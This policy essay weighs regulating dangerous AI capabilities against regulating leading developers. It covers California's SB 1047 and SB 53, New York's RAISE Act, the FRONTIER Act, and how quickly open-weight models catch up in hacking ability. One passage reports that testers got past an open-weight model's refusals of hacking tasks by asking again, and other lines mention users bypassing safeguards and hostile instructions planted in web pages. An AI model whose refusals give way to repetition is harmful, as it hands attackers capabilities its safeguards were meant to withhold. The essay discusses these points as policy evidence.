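# Regulating Dangerous AI Capabilities Wherever They Appear or Regulating the Leading Developers

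## The two ways of writing the rule, and the terms they use

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that acquires its abilities by training on large amounts of data, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The most capable models can help with dangerous work as well as useful work, and lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have spent several years considering how to keep them from helping someone cause a catastrophe. A law for this purpose can bind the leading developers, the few companies that build the most capable models of the day, or it can bind anyone whose model has a specified dangerous capability, however small the company or cheap the model.

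Whether a law regulates a capability or the leading developers may make no difference when it passes, because new capabilities tend to appear first in the most expensive models, which only a few companies can afford. But the cost of building a leading model has kept rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance keeps falling. So the leaders stay few, while more and more others can match what the leaders did two years ago. Only a rule for the capability would cover those others, including start-ups, university laboratories and eventually anyone who can download a file.

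Toner and Fist, drawing on workshops that two American research centres ran in the summer of 2023, traced the same split to two meanings of "frontier AI". The term can mean models at or beyond the current cutting edge, which moves as the field advances. It can also mean any model above a certain level of risk, which in time includes models far behind the cutting edge. They judged the moving definition more feasible, because governments know least about what is coming at the cutting edge. They also conceded that governments probably have to manage both kinds of risk, and that one set of rules may not cover both.

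### Models, makers and users

A trained model is a long list of numbers, which developers call parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model does well, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The total number of operations is the model's *training compute*, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. People write these totals as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of 10^26 FLOP at about $100 million, or one dollar for every 10^18 operations. This rate can be used to convert compute thresholds into dollars, though it overstates the cost as computing gets cheaper.

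The *developer* is whoever originally trains the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. The usual way to alter a model is *fine-tuning*, a further round of training on new data that costs far less than the original training. A *downstream modifier* changes an existing model and supplies the result. A *deployer* uses an AI system or offers a service built on one, often without changing the weights, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. A *hosting platform* is a service from which people download models or on which they run them. One company can have several of these roles.

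A *dangerous capability* is an AI model's ability to cause a severe harm or seriously help someone cause it. Nearly every proposal gives the examples of a model that lets an untrained person produce a biological weapon and one that finds and exploits weaknesses in the computers that run a power grid. The early text of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, used the term "hazardous capability". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), this meant a capability that could enable mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or something comparably severe. The harm also had to be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model.

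Whether a model meets that last condition depends on what it is compared with. A model that only repeats what a search engine already offers adds no danger, which seems right. But if the comparison also includes every model already on the internet, each new release looks only slightly more dangerous than the one before, and none ever crosses the threshold.

### What triggers the law, and what the law then requires

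Arguments about AI laws often conflate what brings somebody under the law (the *trigger*) with what the law then requires them to do (the *duty*).

The rules use four main triggers. An *entity-based trigger* depends on facts about the company, such as its revenue or its spending on AI research. A *compute threshold* depends on how much computation was used to train the model. A *capability trigger* depends on what the model can be shown to do, whoever built it. A *use-based trigger* depends on where the system is used, such as in a hospital or a court. The duties, from lightest to heaviest, are disclosing information to the public or a regulator, testing the model for dangerous capabilities, paying an outside auditor to check the work, and holding back a model whose risks are too great.

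Any trigger can be paired with any duty, and a law's burden depends on the pairing. People who object that a capability trigger would crush small companies usually assume that it comes with a heavy duty. If the duty were a short notice to a regulator, their objection would be much weaker. Likewise, a compute threshold sounds harmless to small developers until they learn that crossing it means they need a licence.

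A law can also use one trigger to start the process and another to decide how far it goes, as SB 1047 was meant to do. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said at a town hall that companies with the largest models would have to test for extreme risks and would face further obligations only if the tests found some. Transformer's *Wiener* also reports Kagan's answer to people who would rather punish misuse after the fact. Kagan said that terrorism is already illegal and that this will not stop a terrorist organisation with a powerful model.

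The triggers also differ in when a developer can tell whether they apply. A company knows its revenue and planned compute before training starts, but nobody knows for certain what a model can do until someone tests it. A pure capability trigger is therefore circular, because a developer has to run the tests to learn whether the law requires them. Anderljung and colleagues saw this difficulty in their own definition of frontier AI. They wanted developers to be able to tell before training whether a model would fall under the rules, so they leaned towards using compute.

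### Four test cases

Four invented cases show how far apart the triggers can land. The last column prices the compute at a dollar for every 10^18 FLOP.

| Case | Who | Compute | Approximate compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large US developer spending $20 billion a year trains a new model | 5×10^26 FLOP | $500 million |
| 2 | A start-up spending $30 million trains a model with a hazardous cyber capability that the leaders had 18 months earlier | 2×10^24 FLOP | $2 million |
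| 3 | A foreign laboratory trains a model and publishes the weights | 3×10^25 FLOP | $30 million |
| 4 | An app maker alters a downloaded model and sells access to it | 10^21 FLOP, for the alteration alone | $1,000 |

Almost any rule can handle Case 1 easily. The start-up in Case 2 is the hard one because its model can do real damage while its budget and compute look unremarkable. A regulator would have worried about the same capability a year and a half earlier, when a company like the one in Case 1 had it. Case 3 adds a developer outside the country and a file that nobody can recall once people have copied it.

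Case 4 may matter even at $1,000, because it takes very little training to change how a model behaves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) compares the data used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 with the amount needed to alter a model's behaviour. A leaked and possibly unreliable specification put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. OpenAI's own guidance implied that fine-tuning starts to shift a model's behaviour at around 200,000 tokens, some 65 million times fewer. A change in behaviour is far less than a new ability to attack a power grid, but the comparison does suggest that a modifier's compute is a poor guide to what the modifier has done.

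### Where the idea of frontier regulation came from

The case for special rules on the most capable models goes back to a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, whose 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that three problems set these models apart from ordinary software. First, dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, and developers may miss them even after release. Second, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable because users keep finding ways around them. Third, capabilities spread. When Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights on public websites within a week. Developers commonly reproduced or improved on other new results within one to two years.

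They therefore proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what companies are building, and enforcement that might go as far as licensing. The minimum standards included risk assessment before release and scrutiny by outside experts.

They defined frontier models by risk, as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition left out narrow systems, such as a program that only designs toxic molecules, which they thought more targeted laws should handle. They admitted that the definition was too loose for a statute and suggested a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP as one workable substitute. The threshold is simple and objective, developers can check in advance whether they will cross it, and anyone who can afford that much compute can probably afford to comply.

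The founding paper also described how the substitute, a fixed compute threshold, would fail. Better training methods get more capability out of the same compute, so models below the threshold grow more likely to be dangerous every year. One remedy the paper considered was a threshold that falls by formula as newer models do better on standard tests. All of this assumed that dangerous models would stay expensive to build. If millions of people could make one, the paper said, governments might do better to regulate how people use such models and to protect against the dangerous uses. Some of its authors preferred to define the frontier as whatever pushes beyond existing capabilities, so the paper already left open the choice between the two kinds of rule.

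### SB 1047

California tried to put the idea into law in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The March version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about ten times the compute used for the largest models at the time. Before training, a developer had to either rule out hazardous capabilities or adopt safeguards, including a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. A developer could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm.

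The same version also covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, judged by common benchmarks, which are standard tests of general ability. Wiener wanted to keep the threshold from becoming outdated as training became more efficient. This clause was close to a capability trigger, but it was based on general performance rather than danger itself.

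Critics objected to the clause on several grounds. The California Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* objected that similar performance on any of several unnamed tests might be enough to bring a model under the bill. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, the bill as it stood that May would have applied to a growing share of AI development over time. The clause would still have covered models that matched today's frontier performance after that level of performance became ordinary.

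Wiener gave way, telling the town hall, "We're not looking to cover startups," and the June text dropped the performance clause. A model now had to exceed 10^26 FLOP *and* cost more than $100 million in compute at market prices. Mowshowitz (2024), in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this change "The Big Flip", and the arithmetic supports the name. Under the March text, if training methods became ten times more efficient, a model with only 10^25 FLOP could match the 2024 standard and fall under the law, so coverage widened as the technology improved. The June text applied only above the larger of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million ÷ *p*, where *p* is the price of one operation. One estimate Mowshowitz cited put 10^26 FLOP at $70 million by then, which already raised the real threshold to about 1.4×10^26 FLOP. Halving that price would double the threshold.

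The invented cases show the reversal. Both texts cover the large developer in Case 1, though the June version would no longer cover the same training run once 10^26 FLOP cost less than $20 million. The foreign model in Case 3 used too little compute to fall under the June text, but it could have met the March standard if its training had been a little over three times as efficient. The start-up in Case 2 would have needed a fiftyfold gain in efficiency to match the general performance of a 2024 frontier model, and its model's skill at hacking would not have mattered under either version.

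Mowshowitz thought the change severely weakened the bill's reach but expected little practical effect at first, since the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million. The old text had covered more developers, but it required little of most of them because their models lagged behind others already known to be safe. One reader replied that the first hazardous models would probably be expensive, which would give the government time to respond before equally dangerous models could be trained for $100 million. That is the best argument for a rule aimed at leaders, but it depends on somebody using the time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognized this, and its amendments let a new state body adjust the compute threshold from 2027 but left the $100 million figure to the legislature.

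The cost test did not end the opposition, and critics now objected for different reasons. The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) complained that a company above the threshold would be regulated permanently, while a competitor could train a model six months later, at lower prices, and escape. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would still cover start-ups, some of which had raised well over $100 million for training. It also pointed to a separate threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning, which three existing models already exceeded. The point about start-ups' budgets is fair, but the count of models is not, because it measured the total training of new models, while the clause applied only to people who put that much *further* training into a model the bill already covered. In any case, Wiener's August amendments exempted anyone who spent less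 than $10 million on fine-tuning, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The app maker in Case 4 would have been exempt, since that limit was ten thousand times what it spent.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) framed the issue as a choice between thresholds of cost and compute and an evaluation of "the system's actual risks". He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting, which is an argument for a trigger based on use. Wiener had already removed the one clause that could reach smaller models, because critics feared it would reach too many. That clause would not have fully met Newsom's objection,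 since a specialised model can be dangerous without being good at everything else.

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on what to do instead. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and urged lawmakers to keep the power to change what the thresholds measure as well as where they are set. California's next bill, SB 53, kept a compute threshold and added a revenue test for "large" frontier developers. According to the Assembly committee's *SB 53* analysis, the legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to objections.

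## How a capability that few can afford comes within reach of many

How quickly California's thresholds would have gone out of date depends on how fast training gets cheaper and who benefits. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model to explain how the leading developers can stay ahead while everyone else reaches the capabilities those leaders used to have.

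### The access effect and the performance effect

Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars on training compute. Hardware prices determine how many operations *b* the money buys, so *b* = H(*i*). The quality of the training methods determines how well the model performs with those operations, so *p* = A(*b*). Performance therefore depends on spending through *p* = A(H(*i*)). Performance can be measured directly, for example by how accurately a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something that performance makes possible, such as writing working code, and it can appear suddenly even when performance improves smoothly.

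As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. A given budget also buys a better model, which they call the *performance effect*. Because both effects come from the same improvements, a discovery that lets a university laboratory match last year's best model also lets the richest company surpass that model.

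Their example has three actors: a large investor in compute, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. "Capability X" appears once a model's performance passes a certain level, which nobody can afford at first. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to reach that level. With further improvement the company reaches it too, and eventually the individual, but by then the large investor is well past X and may have found something new. If X is dangerous, a leading developer will have it first, and for a while will be the only one that does.

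But leading developers won't necessarily reach a dangerous capability first. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and a small laboratory could build such a tool before any leading developer did. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but their equations don't prove this. The leaders' advantage also shrinks when there is a limit to how well a task can be done. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more now improves them by almost nothing and other developers can catch up.

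### How long the wait is

The model gives no dates, but a little arithmetic supplies them. If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* every year, something that costs *C*₀ today will cost *C*₀/*g*^*t* after *t* years. An actor with a budget *B* can afford it once that figure falls to *B*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*B*) / ln *g* years.

For a capability that costs $100 million today, the waits are:

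| Budget | Wait if cost falls threefold a year | Wait if cost falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 1.1 years | 6 months |
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| $1,000 | 10.5 years | 5 years |

Each tenfold cut in an actor's budget lengthens its wait for the capability by the same amount of time, so an actor much poorer than the leaders is years behind them rather than decades.

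Multiplying the two kinds of progress gives a plausible *g* of about 3.6. In the figures that Pilz and colleagues collected, the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. Better methods halved the compute needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Their examples of total training cost show similar rates. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a factor of about 3.2 a year.

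But the leading developers also spend more each year. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier models much as aviation regulators certify aircraft, reports that investment in frontier training had doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year. Each year's new capabilities therefore start out 2.5 times as expensive as the previous year's. With *g* at 3.6, a developer whose budget stays flat waits about nine months longer for a capability that appears in 2027 than for one that appeared in 2026.

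### What has happened to costs since

Most leading developers no longer disclose what they spend on training, so recent evidence relies on estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single Capabilities Index and lists estimated training compute beside many of the scores. Three pairs of models from its data show how much less compute a follower needed to reach about the same score or a better one:

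| Earlier model | Score | FLOP | Later model | Score | FLOP | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 2.1×10^25 | DeepSeek-V3 | 133 | 3.3×10^24 | 21 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 142 | 3.3×10^25 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 142 | 4.0×10^24 | 3 months |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 147 | 5.0×10^26 | Kimi K2.5 | 148 | 5.8×10^24 | under 7 months |

The GPT-4 comparison implies that compute needs fell at least 2.8 times a year. If chips kept improving at the older rate, cost fell about fourfold a year, close to the historical figure. The other pairs are too close together in time to give a sensible annual rate, since an eightfold drop in three months would become more than 4,000-fold over a year. But they do show that developers use vastly different amounts of compute to reach the same score. Epoch AI marks its estimate for Grok 4 as speculative,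 but even if it is several times too high, Kimi K2.5 needed a small fraction of the compute. The first company to reach a capability rarely does so as cheaply as possible, so a follower may not have to wait for the whole field to improve before reaching it at lower cost.

These figures allow a rough check on a forecast in *Certified Safe* that a capability costing over $150 million would cost $1 million by 2028. Starting from 2024, costs would have to fall by a factor of about 3.5 each year, which roughly continues the earlier trend. On that path, the capability would have cost about $23 million at the start of 2026. At a dollar for every 10^18 FLOP, Kimi K2.5 cost about $6 million to train, and it scored as well as a model whose compute would have cost $500 million. By mid-2024, Google's small Gemma 2 9B, trained with about $430,000 of compute, had come within about two points of GPT-4's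 June 2023 version.

Judged by general test scores, the forecast looks too cautious, if anything. But these sums cover only the final training run, and leave out staff, failed attempts and any larger model whose answers the small one learned from. General scores also don't measure danger, so a specific dangerous capability may or may not follow the same path by 2028.

Using a model has become cheaper too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared the prices of pairs of models, counting only hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. The drop was much smaller in another pair, from $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 to $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight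 model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. These are advertised prices and include whatever profit each company takes, so they are a better guide to what an attacker would pay than to how fast the technology improved.

### Copying a model instead of training one

The waits given so far are for actors that train their own models. Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone does this, but later drop the assumption because an actor can also get a capability by paying for a developer's service, downloading published weights or stealing unpublished ones. A paid service gives access at once, but the developer can monitor customers and cut them off, which it cannot do with people who download published weights.

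Once people can download a model, how soon they get a capability depends mainly on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish, and hardly at all on their own. The foreign laboratory in Case 3 can spend $30 million. If a capability costs $100 million today and costs fall threefold a year, the laboratory can train a matching model in 1.1 years. The app maker in Case 4, with $1,000, would need 10.5 years to train one but can download the laboratory's as soon as it appears. If someone steals the original model, the wait can be close to zero.

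*Distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, lowers the starting cost *C*₀ without changing *g*, the rate at which costs fall. If costs fall threefold a year and distillation made a capability ten times cheaper to reach, a follower would reach it 2.1 years sooner. The Decoder reports that the US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of distilling from Anthropic. If the accusation is right, a leading developer can shorten its own lead by selling access to its models.

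The start-up in Case 2 matches an 18-month-old capability with $2 million of compute. If the leaders had spent $500 million to reach that capability, costs would have to fall about 40-fold a year for the start-up to match it from scratch, far faster than the long-run trend. The case is realistic if the leaders spent far more than they needed to, if the capability needed only a small part of what they spent, or if the start-up learned from somebody else's model. All three happen or plausibly could, but lawmakers are much more likely to face thousands of people running or altering a model that one company published than thousands of small companies training dangerous models from scratch.

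They still need hardware to run it on, but the hardware requirements are falling too. In August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics chips were matching frontier performance within a year. Willison (2026) noted a year later that Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion parameters, scored on one general index within a point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

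### How far behind open-weight models are

Downloading a model is much faster than training one, so the gap between the best closed and open-weight models is the most important diffusion lag to measure. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test is generous to the open model, which only had to win in 5% of the comparisons when Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results. Requiring the open model to have the higher score lengthens the gap to six months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average at three months.

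*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) started instead from the day each major open-weight model's weights became public. It counted back to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as well on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale built for comparisons over time. Several flagship models were roughly two to six months behind. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175.

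Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. This is the diffusion lag for its level of performance, because anyone could download that level 64 days after Anthropic first sold it. Raschka also lists the model as 93 days behind, which is correct if the days are counted up to 3 December instead. That figure grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

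Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar answer by comparing the length of tasks that models can finish, measured by how long they would take a person. Open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates continued, the gap would close. Epoch AI's averages showed the gap widening slightly, though, so it is hard to say whether open models are catching up in general.

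The lag tends to be longer for dangerous capabilities. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best models of four months earlier. On the networks, it did as well as a model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

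Kimi K3 lagged further behind the best US models in hacking than in general ability. It was about three months behind in Raschka's general comparison, but on a 32-step simulated attack it reached step 17 on average while the best US models reached 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also lagged more in hacking, partly by design. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before publishing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that it matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. It was therefore about five months behind on hacking when its weights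 came out, compared with two months in general. Moonshot's precaution may have helped, but a frontier hacking ability still became downloadable within half a year.

### What a benchmark lag leaves out

All these lags are measured from the date a leading developer releases a model. Leaders may have had the same capability privately for months before then, which would make the true lag from first appearance longer. The extra time helps a regulator only if someone tells the regulator about the capability before the release.

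Public benchmarks also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise those scores. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions developers could not see. The estimated gap depends just as much on which models are compared. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says open developers did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was more than a year old. Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind the proprietary frontier.

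Other omissions make the lag look safer than it is. Two models with the same score are not equally dangerous if one company can monitor its users and the other has given up that ability. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, as a determined attacker might. On the other hand, its simulated networks had no active defenders. In July AISI also warned that its estimate of the average lag did not predict when open models would match the large advances that leading models had made in April.

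### What a rule on the leaders buys

A law that binds only the leading developers covers a new dangerous capability until somebody outside the law has it too. The length of this diffusion lag depends on whom the lawmaker is worried about. For hacking, recent measurements suggest it takes four to seven months before anyone can download the capability. A company with $1 million to train its own model could have to wait several years. Pilz and colleagues call the time before a capability reaches malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period".

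Regulators cannot use all of that time. If the lag is six months and the developer takes two months to discover the capability and one to report it, three months remain. An annual report could easily arrive after the weights of an equivalent model are online. Requiring developers to test and report *before* release works much better, because regulators also gain the time between the model's completion and its release. The timing of testing and reporting may therefore matter as much as which companies the law covers.

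The remaining months help only if people use them to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software or starting to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Some capabilities may favour attackers so heavily that no realistic preparation would be enough. For those, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the spread of the capability itself. A rule that covers only the leading developers cannot do that once others can build or publish the same thing.

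For the same reason, a pause by the leading developers would have limited effect, because training would keep getting cheaper for everyone else. Open-weight developers are four to seven months behind the leaders on hacking, so a pause much longer than that could eliminate the lead that would let the leaders' models help with defence. The followers might slow down too if they have been learning from the leaders' models, but nobody knows by how much.

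## Rules that bind companies by size and spending

A law aimed at the leading developers has to define them. Compute is one way to identify them, but it is measured for a single model, and a company builds many. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should instead identify companies by how much they spend on developing AI. Three American states and a bill in Congress now use partial versions of this idea.

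### Why regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan focus mainly on what should bring a company under the law and take no position on how heavy its duties should be. A covered company might only have to publish its safety practices, or it might face inspections as strict as a nuclear plant's. They base their case on the premises that companies change more slowly than models, that much of the danger lies in how a company behaves, and that regulators can watch only a few companies well.

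They count between five and ten American companies that build frontier models, and that group changes slowly. Models and the methods that make them capable change much faster. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly used too little compute to fall under SB 1047. A legislature that bases its law on a property of models has to keep rewriting it, and few legislators have the expertise to do so. They can more easily track which companies are spending billions.

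A rule about models, such as one requiring a safety report for every new model, also has to define when a model counts as new. This is difficult because developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. A broad definition would require a report for every small change, and a narrow one would miss changes that matter. A law about companies could avoid the need for a definition by requiring developers to report at regular intervals on any dangerous capability they had found in anything they were building or running. They would also report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

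The premise about conduct is illustrated with examples that no rule about a model's properties would cover. A company might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might keep a model to itself and use it to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the company's staff and other software. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, one might be able to carry out complicated plans but lack secret knowledge about biological weapons that a much weaker model has but can't do much with.

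American law already makes a similar distinction between drugs and banks. Regulators approve each drug separately, because a manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a drug riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail, so regulators watch the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, since a widely used model needs constant protection against people who bypass its safeguards or plant hostile instructions in web pages it will read.

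The comparison works well for a model that runs on its developer's computers. It is less convincing for an open-weight model, because the developer can do little about the copies after publication, as with a drug that has left the factory.

The premise about regulators' scarce attention is the easiest to accept, at least while only the leading developers have a capability. Agencies struggle to hire experts, and it seems sensible to focus the ones they have on the companies most likely to produce something new. A high threshold also spares start-ups the paperwork. But once others have the same capability, a regulator that watches only the leaders saves effort by ignoring a danger it already knows about.

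Ball and Ramakrishnan also want the law to help the public learn about the dangers. If a law applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, companies would have a reason not to look for any. A company that is covered because of its spending can't avoid the law by not looking. In a footnote, though, they allow that it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities, if lawmakers draft the trigger cautiously. That makes their position more compatible with a combined law than their main argument suggests.

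### A threshold of $1 billion a year

Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The law would therefore reach a newcomer with plans to spend that much before it had trained anything. Coverage doesn't depend on revenue or compute, so a company that meets the spending threshold is covered even if it has no product. The duties can extend to everything the company builds, including small models.

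Dollar thresholds go out of date too. Company spending that grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate *Certified Safe* reported for frontier training, would go from $100 million to $1 billion in two and a half years. A threshold that covers ten companies today could soon cover many more, some well behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers may have to adjust the figure, but expect this to happen much less often than with a threshold based on models.

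An obvious way to avoid the law is to split the company. A developer that spends $1.8 billion a year could divide the work among three subsidiaries that each spend $600 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with this tactic in other fields. Banking regulators look at whether companies are under common control, and labour law can treat nominally separate firms as one employer if they operate as a single business. With so few companies at the frontier, a suspicious restructuring would also be hard to hide. This reply addresses subsidiaries but does less about independent companies that cooperate by contract, such as one that invents training methods and another that trains models with them, because neither controls the other.

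### California, New York and Illinois

Ball and Ramakrishnan also call it a sensible intermediate step to regulate a whole company's conduct once it trains one model above a compute threshold. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble this approach. All three set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

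Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a basic report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these larger companies.

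Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act is stricter than California's law in some ways. Large developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

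The fines are small for the leading developers. The developer in Case 1 spends $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. The revenue test also has a gap. A developer with rich investors and few customers could spend billions and train a model far above 10^26 FLOP, yet stay in the lighter tier until its revenue reached the threshold.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Congress has considered replacing these state rules with a national one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill that grew out of the draft, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives,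 2026). It sorts developers into three tiers, and those in higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
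| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a government-licensed organisation to assess continuously whether its safety measures are good enough |

The dollar figures are total spending over the previous 36 months, which a company recalculates at the start of each month. The middle tier therefore begins at an average of $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. Using a three-year total stops a company from dropping out of a tier by delaying one expensive training run. But it delays coverage of a fast-growing company, because the total includes two earlier years of lower spending. A developer whose spending grows 2.5-fold a year reaches the $10 billion total only when it is spending about $6.4 billion a year.

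The states measure a company's size by revenue alone, so the federal bill's spending test catches some companies that the states leave in their lighter tier. A developer that earns $100 million a year and spends $500 million has too little revenue for the states' heavier duties, but after three years at that rate it would be well inside the federal bill's middle tier. Spending is a useful measure because it shows what a company is trying to build and usually rises before sales do. Representative Scott Franklin of Florida, a co-sponsor, gave a weaker reason in the announcement from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He said that tying coverage to substantial research and development investment would leave smaller innovators free to build, but a high revenue threshold would do that too.

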